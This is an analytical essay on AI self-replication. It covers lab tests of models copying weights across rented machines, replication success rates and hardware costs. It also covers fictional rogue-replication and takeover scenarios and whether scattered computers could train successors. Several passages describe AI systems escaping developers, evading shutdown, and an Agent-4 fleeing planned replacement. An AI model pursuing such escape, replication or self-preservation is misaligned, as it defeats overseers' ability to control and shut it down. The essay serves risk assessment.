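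The strongest models did better, but they copied another model's weights instead of their own. Claude Opus 4.6 installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 did so in 33%. Both ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights. Among earlier versions, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5, released less than a year before the test, in none. The skills are improving fast, but a closed model would still have to obtain its own weights before it could run anywhere else.

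In another test, Air and colleagues started the 27-billion-parameter model on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had rented all four machines, each with an 80-gigabyte chip, and had arranged for every copy to find the next target.

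A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before someone shuts it down. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B tried to copy themselves, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to make one working copy, and each failed attempt could alert a defender. Better models would need fewer attempts, but any model would need more against targets with normal defences.

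University researchers tested a similar prototype, which could run its model on the graphics chips of the machines it reached. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI* that the prototype found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited 53% of those and then copied itself in 88% of cases using ready-made tools. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%. According to Centrum.cz, the researchers kept the system in an isolated network and withheld some details because of the risk of misuse.

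Zhou and Freeman asked whether this could work on much weaker hardware. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model got a model running on eight of the nine types of device they tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from China, could do the whole sequence in a simplified test. Banyan Hill reports that it spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and to seven in the fifth.

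In those trials, GLM-5.2 did the work while the devices received a smaller model. The trials did not show whether a model small enough for the devices is also capable enough to spread from them, which is the hardest part of the problem. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The researchers have not shown any model spreading among real household devices in ordinary use.

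Spreading would also be slow. Centrum.cz reports that the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get a copy running on a device, and the larger one took 71 to 150 hours. Growing from one copy to 133,000 requires about 17 doublings. That would take 20 to 106 days if each doubling took 28 to 150 hours and nothing interrupted the process. Defenders could do a great deal in that time, although Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out that they would have no central machine to switch off.

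When each instance of the 9-billion-parameter model left notes for the next about what had worked and what had failed, the success rate for setting up a device rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. This required no training, so copies on very weak hardware could get better at a particular job even though the model itself would stay the same.

AI companies now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once used it as a threshold for stronger safeguards but dropped that threshold in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

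### Whose hardware the agents used

Outside the laboratory, agents caused trouble on other people's machines in 2026, but public accounts don't show that they moved their weights there. Dagens PS reports that OpenAI agents got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also describes agents on Tencent's cloud that made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from a Chinese map service. Tencent traced these attempts to an evaluation of another organisation's model and said the agents had browsed the web in unplanned ways. In such a case, the company running the evaluation can end the agents' activity by stopping the evaluation.

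Criminals have found another source of computing power in other people's AI services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes a malicious agent designed to use these services at their owners' expense. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured its instructions with a decoy service in the summer of 2026. The decoy did not carry out the attack, so the case shows what the agent's makers intended but not how well the agent worked.

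*Personality self-replicators* considers agents that can reproduce without copying a model, such as those built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. A few text files hold the agent's instructions and memories, and it reproduces by copying them to another computer. Almost any computer has room for them. The agent still depends on a model running somewhere else, so the model's owner can cut it off. It also can't retrain the model, because it doesn't have the weights.

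### How large a population could become

In 2024, METR analyzed rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues credit this analysis with defining the threat. At the time, METR saw no decisive barrier to such agents reaching large numbers, but opinions differed on whether they would ever control as many as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

That amount would have been 0.05% of all AI hardware sold by the end of 2025. It could hold 625 copies of Mistral Large 4 on 16 chips each, or 10,000 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model. Renting it would cost between $131 million and $263 million a year. If all of it were in one cluster, it could train the 70-billion-parameter example model in a little over three days, but a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than five years. A rogue population of this size could therefore train respectable small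 models but would remain far from the frontier.

The main reply is that the world could shut rogue agents out of most new chips. A few companies make nearly all AI chips, and buyers would have a strong reason to guard them once the threat was obvious. If the agents kept 10,000 H100-equivalents while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, their share would fall from 0.05% to under 0.003% in three years. A growing population of agents would also be easier to notice.

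People who took the threat seriously accepted much of this when they debated it. They argued that roughly human-level rogue agents might be hard to eliminate completely, because so many chips are already spread around the world and some countries might enforce the rules less strictly than others. They did not claim that these agents would get 5% of the world's chips or compete with a well-funded company.

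The reply is less convincing about survival than about research. Agents that got no new chips could still benefit from better software that others published. If a new open model matched the last one with a third of the computing, the agents could switch to it and do three times as much on their old hardware. They would still fall behind companies that had both the better software and new chips.

### The forecast of 100,000 rogue copies

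In May 2025, Alvin Ånestrand published *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative version of AI 2027 in which large numbers of AIs run outside anyone's control. The first wave starts in mid-2026, after someone releases the weights of a capable model. By November, about 100,000 copies are running. The number reaches a million by April 2027, after Agent-2's weights leak, and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

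Growth is very fast at first and then slows. To go from one copy to 100,000 in five months, the population would have to double about every nine days. The next tenfold increase also takes about five months, with the population doubling about every six weeks. Ånestrand expects the population to approach a limit set by bottlenecks and by efforts to shut the copies down.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have found a population anything like this. O'Reilly said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had used a local language model to spread this way outside a test. On 31 October, Bonifacic (2026) still described self-replicating models as a future development in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* Some copies may have gone unnoticed, but 100,000 would be much harder to miss, especially since in the scenario governments are hunting them and newspapers are writing about them.

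Ånestrand's forecast was more accurate about what models could do. By May 2026, slightly before his date for the first wave, Air and colleagues had shown that open models could complete the whole copying sequence under easy conditions. He seems to have underestimated how much harder it is for models to support themselves while real defenders try to stop them than to succeed in a test.

His numbers also require a lot of hardware. If each of the 100,000 copies had 16 chips of its own, they would use 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 and about 5% of everything sold by mid-2026. Rent would be between $21 billion and $42 billion a year. With one chip each, the copies would use only 0.3% of the stock, and rent would be between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion a year. That is easier to believe, but the model would have to be much smaller.

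The later figures depend even more on copies sharing weights. On Dean's assumptions, the world has about 67 million H100-equivalents in mid-2027, and Agent-2 needs 63 to hold its weights. If 1.7 million copies each ran on their own chips, they would need 107 million, which is more than the world's supply. If they shared weights on the efficient chips that Dean describes, they would need only about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the total. But those chips are concentrated in a company's data centres, where the authorities could find them much more easily than copies scattered across the world.

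A commenter on the LessWrong post of the AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline, apparently Ånestrand himself, wrote that Agent-2's size limits the population to a few million copies. That limit is reasonable if many copies share hardware, but too high if most run on separate hardware.

### Could the rogue copies improve themselves?

In the scenario, experts reassure the public that rogue AIs lack the computing power to improve much. The copies can only fine-tune their weights (adjust them with a little more training) or write better software to run around the model. Some join online communities that work on AI development, but they stay well behind the leading companies.

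This is clearly right for a single copy. At 30% of peak speed, the 16 H100s that run Mistral Large 4 would need about 3,400 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. But small experiments would be practical, since the same chips could train a 1-billion-parameter test model on 20 billion tokens in under eight hours.

A copy may lack the hardware even for fine-tuning. A common way of training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips must hold gradients and other values for each weight as well as the weight itself. For Mistral Large 4, that comes to 16.8 terabytes, the memory of 210 H100s, which is 13 times as many as the copy needs to run. Training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged takes much less memory, but it changes the model less.

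The claim is less obvious for the whole population. If 100,000 copies had 16 chips each, all those chips in one well-connected cluster could match Grok 4's training run in 12 days. In the scenario, this doesn't happen because the hardware is scattered and the copies have different goals. About 70% are trying to earn money, 20% are engaged in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are trying to cause destruction. A copy that switched from earning money to training a successor would also lose the income it uses to rent its chips.

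Ånestrand does not apply the same limit to a much more capable AI. In October 2027, Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model, escapes and starts developing Agent-5 on hardware outside the company. Its ability to do so is easier to believe if Agent-4 had already done part of the work at OpenBrain, as he suggested while planning the story, and if Agent-5 needs less compute than Agent-4, as it does in AI 2027. Without those advantages, Agent-4 would face the same shortage as the earlier rogue copies. The United States and China eventually respond with secure hardware designed to keep rogue AIs from getting any compute.

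### Other escapes

Four other stories about escaped AIs make different assumptions about where the copies run and where they improve.

| Story | Where the copies run | Do people notice the escape? | Where the AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | At the developer, with spies and on the internet | No | Mainly at the developer |
| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Outside its developer, DeepMind | Yes, at once | The story does not cover this |
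| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | On rented chips, then on a billion devices | Not at first | On the hardware it has taken over |
| *AI and Leviathan* | On infected computers | Yes | Probably very little |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline*, after Agent-4 escapes | On infrastructure outside OpenBrain | Yes | On that infrastructure |

In *AI and Leviathan*, several weak AIs spread like malware, and countries respond by taking control of computing and telecommunications. The AIs do limited damage, partly because shortages of data and compute also hold back AI in general. An early escape by weak AIs could leave the world better prepared for a stronger AI, though people might still be unable to stop a superintelligence.

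In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, an AI called ALICE escapes from DeepMind, and the company announces that it will focus on disabling ALICE. Within days, ALICE contacts the American president with demands. One suggested reason is that it needs more compute to improve itself. If so, it would have lost the hardware it most needed when it escaped.

*How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* has the most convincing hardware assumptions of the five. Copies of an AI called U3 escape unnoticed, while the original stays at its developer and keeps improving on the company's chips and electricity. The escaped copies need only enough hardware to run and act. This avoids the shortage that Ånestrand's early rogue AIs face, but it lasts only as long as the developer suspects nothing.

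Branwen's Clippy has no such supply. Its copies have to find their own hardware and also do the research, so the story works only if a billion ordinary devices can do much of the work of a large cluster.

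## Can many scattered computers do the work of one large cluster?

One reader of Branwen's story estimated a roughly 100,000-fold penalty for running Clippy on scattered devices and gave two reasons. Chips built for a single task can beat general-purpose ones by about that much, as custom chips did in Bitcoin mining. Messages between two clouds also take tens of milliseconds, while a message inside a supercomputer can take less than 100 nanoseconds. Branwen replied that GPUs are already the specialised chips for neural networks, and that there are methods for spreading a network over many machines.

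Branwen is right about graphics cards. If specialised hardware were 10,000 times faster at this work, nobody would train models on NVIDIA's GPUs. In a 2026 training run described below, the cards in the middle of the network, mostly gaming and workstation models, averaged a little over a third of an H100's peak speed. But many household devices have no such card. If each of the 133,000 copies in Zhou and Freeman's estimate needs 15 TV boxes, the fleet has 2 million boxes and at most the computing power of 40 H100s, which is at least 50,000 boxes per H100. The reader's figure is therefore about right for the weakest devices.

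The argument about delays is weaker. A message that takes 100,000 times as long slows the work by that much only if the machines do nothing except wait for messages. A machine that computes for 12 seconds and then waits 30 milliseconds loses 0.25% of its time. One that computes for only a millisecond before the same wait takes 31 times as long as it would without the wait. The slowdown therefore depends on the task, and on how often the machines exchange data and how much they send.

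*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested one case, in which eight GPUs trained a small model on very long texts. Links of 300 megabits a second, 333 times slower than the cluster's, made training more than 20 times slower. Compressing the data the GPUs exchanged made the slow links almost as good as the fast ones.

### Searching and running

Parallel search needs the least communication. Each machine holds a complete copy of the model, receives a problem and sends back an answer. A 1,000-token answer is about 4 kilobytes of text, which takes less than a millisecond to send at 100 megabits a second. If the problem divides into independent parts, a thousand machines can do nearly a thousand times the work of one.

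A model too large for one machine has to run on several. Over the internet, they usually form a pipeline, in which each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. For a 70-billion-parameter model that represents each token by 8,192 numbers, each machine sends the next about 16 kilobytes per token, which takes 1.3 milliseconds at 100 megabits a second. The network delay between machines adds much more time. With five machines, each 30 milliseconds from the next, a token takes at least 157 milliseconds, so the copy can write about six tokens a second.

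Real systems come close to this. In BigScience's *Petals*, each volunteer loads part of a model onto a consumer graphics card. The network runs the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at up to 6 tokens a second and the 180-billion-parameter Falcon at up to 4. These speeds are enough for a conversation, though a single H100 could generate up to 48 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter example model.

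Longer chains are slower. Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits per weight would need at least 22 cards with 24 gigabytes each, and the delays between cards alone would limit it to 1.5 tokens a second. Clippy's uncompressed weights would fill 6,250 phones with 8 gigabytes each, and each token would take more than three minutes if it had to pass through all of them in turn. A pipeline can work on many texts at once, so its total output may still be respectable even though each copy runs slowly.

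Data centres run a copy faster by splitting every layer across several chips, which must combine their results at each layer. With 80 layers and 30 milliseconds per exchange, each token would take at least 2.4 seconds over the internet. Latency makes this method too slow for scattered computers, which is why networks like Petals use pipelines instead.

### Training over a slow link

Training is harder because the machines have to coordinate their changes to the weights. In the simplest method, called data parallelism, every site has a complete copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of each step, the sites average the changes they have computed, one number per weight. For the 70-billion-parameter example model, each site's changes take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number.

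Imbue, an AI company, describes a cluster of 4,088 H100s in which every GPU has its own 400-gigabit-per-second link. The table compares one such link with a fast home connection, assuming 2 trillion tokens of training text and 8.4 million tokens per step, or about 238,000 steps.

| | 400 gigabits a second | 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange of 140 gigabytes | 2.8 seconds | 3.1 hours |
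| Whole run, exchanging at every step | 7.7 days | 85 years |
| Whole run, exchanging every 500 steps | 22 minutes | 62 days |

The computing itself takes 33 days on a thousand H100s, or about 12 seconds a step. Exchanging data over home connections at every step would be far too slow. Exchanging it every 500 steps would add an average of about 22 seconds to each step, so the run would take 95 days if computing stopped during each exchange.

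These times are underestimates, because each site has to send its own changes and receive the average, which roughly doubles the traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts traffic in both directions and assumes a larger model of 671 billion parameters, more precise numbers and a slower upload speed of 60 megabits a second. It estimates that exchanging changes at every step would take 5,000 years.

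Each site also needs enough memory for the whole model and its training values. At 16 bytes per parameter, the example model needs 1.12 terabytes, or the memory of 14 H100s. A thousand H100s could therefore form at most 71 such sites, each with far more memory than a home computer.

### Fewer and smaller exchanges

The idea of exchanging every 500 steps comes from DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. One round works like this:

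1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains by itself for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference summarises everything it learned in the round.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the starting weights, and the next round begins.

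If θ is the shared set of weights, θᵣ is what site r has after its own training, and R is the number of sites, the update is:

new θ = θ − α × (1/R) × Σ(θ − θᵣ)

The factor α sets the size of the change. When α is 1, the new weights are the average of all the sites' weights. The original method also adds momentum, which carries part of earlier changes into the next one.

The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them doesn't fully correct this. The loss of quality was small with up to 500 steps per round, but it grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the training compute would. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, the same result would take about six times as much compute, but nobody has tested the method with anywhere near that many.

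Later methods also make each exchange smaller. Sites can round the numbers they send to 4 bits or fewer. They can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds. Streaming DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues. Combined with 4-bit numbers, this cuts the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with exchanging at every step. Google's researchers are still developing the approach, most recently in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* by Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026).

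### Twenty servers and a 72-billion-parameter model

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest well-documented training run over the internet, which used such a method. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did. A blockchain network called Bittensor coordinated and paid them, and software checked whether each contribution improved the model.

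The participants trained for 30 steps per round, which took 20 minutes. From each block of 4,096 changes, they sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 that 32-bit numbers would need, a 146-fold reduction. One participant's update for the whole model shrank from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they give. Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits a second takes 143 seconds, and downloading updates from 19 other participants at 500 megabits a second takes ten minutes. Either the actual connections were much faster or much of the transfer happened during computing. If transfers ran at the stated speeds and did not overlap with computing, the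 chips would have been busy about 62% of the time, which would still be workable.

The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, while Meta's 2023 Llama 2 model of similar size scored 65.6%. It was trained on about half as much text as Llama 2, though differences in the text's quality may explain how it scored higher with less. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

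These settings imply that the whole run took about 5,500 rounds of exchange. In Branwen's story, Clippy has time for only about 24 rounds among its billion devices, so it would need a learning method that works with hundreds of times fewer rounds than the best documented run.

### Training on graphics cards

Pipelines allow training on smaller machines because no machine has to hold the whole model. However, the machines must pass data forwards and backwards for every piece of text, rather than once a round. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that each piece of text produced 671 megabits at every boundary between machines, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. They restricted the model so that a hundredth as much data carries the same information, which cuts the time to about 0.03 seconds plus the network delay.

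Their company, Pluralis Research, used this system in May and June 2026 to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Outsiders contributed 330 machines in total, about 60 at a time, and joined or left more than 1,200 times. Around step 40,000 many of them dropped out at once, but training recovered within a few thousand steps.

The system produced 63% as many tokens per unit of peak computing speed as an H100 cluster. Its training results were slightly worse than those of a comparison run in a conventional cluster. Both runs used the same compression, so the gap reflects the effect of unreliable machines and connections, but not of compression.

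Together, the cards had the peak speed of about 40 H100s. At 63% efficiency, they did roughly the work of 25 H100s in a data centre. Renting 25 H100s for 40 days would cost between $36,000 and $72,000 at the prices Denain and Wu assume. The run was a technical achievement, but anyone able to rent a few servers could have done the same amount of computing.

The participants' machines were also much better than typical home computers. Each needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, a 200-megabit connection and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Half had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so many were probably servers. Pluralis supplied another 44 machines, including all those that ran the first and last parts of the model.

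Larger models could make pipelines more efficient. Doubling the width of a model doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a pipeline of modest GPUs trained a 1-billion-parameter model with only about 20% lower output than a cluster. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), however, reports training models of up to 1 billion parameters on mixed GPUs at different sites but expects models of 70 billion or more to need new strategies.

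### How far behind the frontier

The table compares four internet runs with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The operation counts for Consilience and Covenant-72B use the approximation 6 × N × D.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Machines at one time | Reported efficiency | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | Computing 82% of the time | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times as many |
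| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | – | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as many |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 servers with 160 B200s | Computing 94.5% of the time | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times as many |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | About 100 graphics cards | 63% of an H100 cluster's output | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 times as many |

OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025, running at 30% of peak speed, could have done all the computing for Covenant-72B in about 15 minutes. A large run also doesn't guarantee a good model. When Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers. Its developer, Nous Research, said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run had shown that training at this scale over the internet was possible, and that the company would now concentrate on quality.

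Some companies claim larger models. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) said it had trained one with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over 1-gigabit links. It began retraining the model in public in March 2026 and promised to release the weights and test results at the end. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration in May 2026 with 176 billion parameters on four internet-connected machines. A large model can be trained for only a few steps, so little can be inferred about total compute from either claim.

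Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used to train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Growth in 2026 looks much slower, since Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience and no larger run with published results seems to have followed.

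After the team behind Covenant-72B left its part of the Bittensor network, the network planned a model with a trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), but in August it released Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Each participant had tried to improve on the current best model by training a challenger from it, which replaced it only if it was measurably better. This method needs hardly any communication, but 1,960 of the 2,163 challengers failed, and their training contributed nothing to the final weights.

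### Finding enough machines

Epoch AI thinks slow connections won't limit the size of training runs over the internet any time soon, but it is less confident that anyone could gather enough computers. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took to train. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that internet networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably won't match the largest AI training runs this decade.

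In both comparisons, the computers' owners chose to take part, for a good cause or for money. An AI that hijacked computers would have to work without the owners' help, and the network traffic could reveal the hijacking. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to download about 2 terabytes a day. The participants also exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, an internet company, which could have closed the accounts. A rogue AI could design a system without such a central service, but it would still have to move the data.

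A few large sites are much easier to combine than many small ones. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that companies have trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that companies could link sites in different regions when no single place has enough electricity. The distance between sites matters less than how much computing power each one has and how fast its links are.

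That fits what the AI researcher Ege Erdil says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. He thought training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible, but that it might be possible across several small data centres. The participants in Covenant-72B resembled very small data centres, and together they used only about a thousandth of the computation that went into training Grok 4.

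### What a scattered AI could do

A scattered AI could do well at anything that splits into separate jobs, each small enough for one machine. It could search for software flaws, try many approaches to a proof or hold thousands of conversations at once. Clippy's decision to use its rented machines for search instead of training is therefore one of the more plausible parts of Branwen's story.

Small experiments also suit scattered machines. A graphics card with a third of an H100's speed could train a 1-billion-parameter test model on 20 billion tokens in about two weeks, and a thousand cards could test a thousand ideas in that time, exchanging only the results. The AI could improve its methods this way, but it would need a cluster when small tests didn't predict what would work in large models.

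Some training can be partly scattered too. In reinforcement learning, separate machines can run the model's attempts at a task. Prime Intellect, a company that builds such networks, used more than 800 machines to produce attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-2. Those machines did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the weights. Each new version of the weights is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits and takes 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second, but the method still works with attempts from a version a few steps old. An AI with one good cluster could therefore use scattered machines to add to its computing power.

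A self-improving AI would still need large data centres to train a successor from scratch. A network like the one Pluralis used would need about 1.6 million graphics cards to match Grok 4's training run in 40 days, even if it lost no efficiency at 16,000 times the size. The AI would also need large data centres to run a very large model at high speed, because that depends on short delays between chips, and compression doesn't shorten the distance signals travel.
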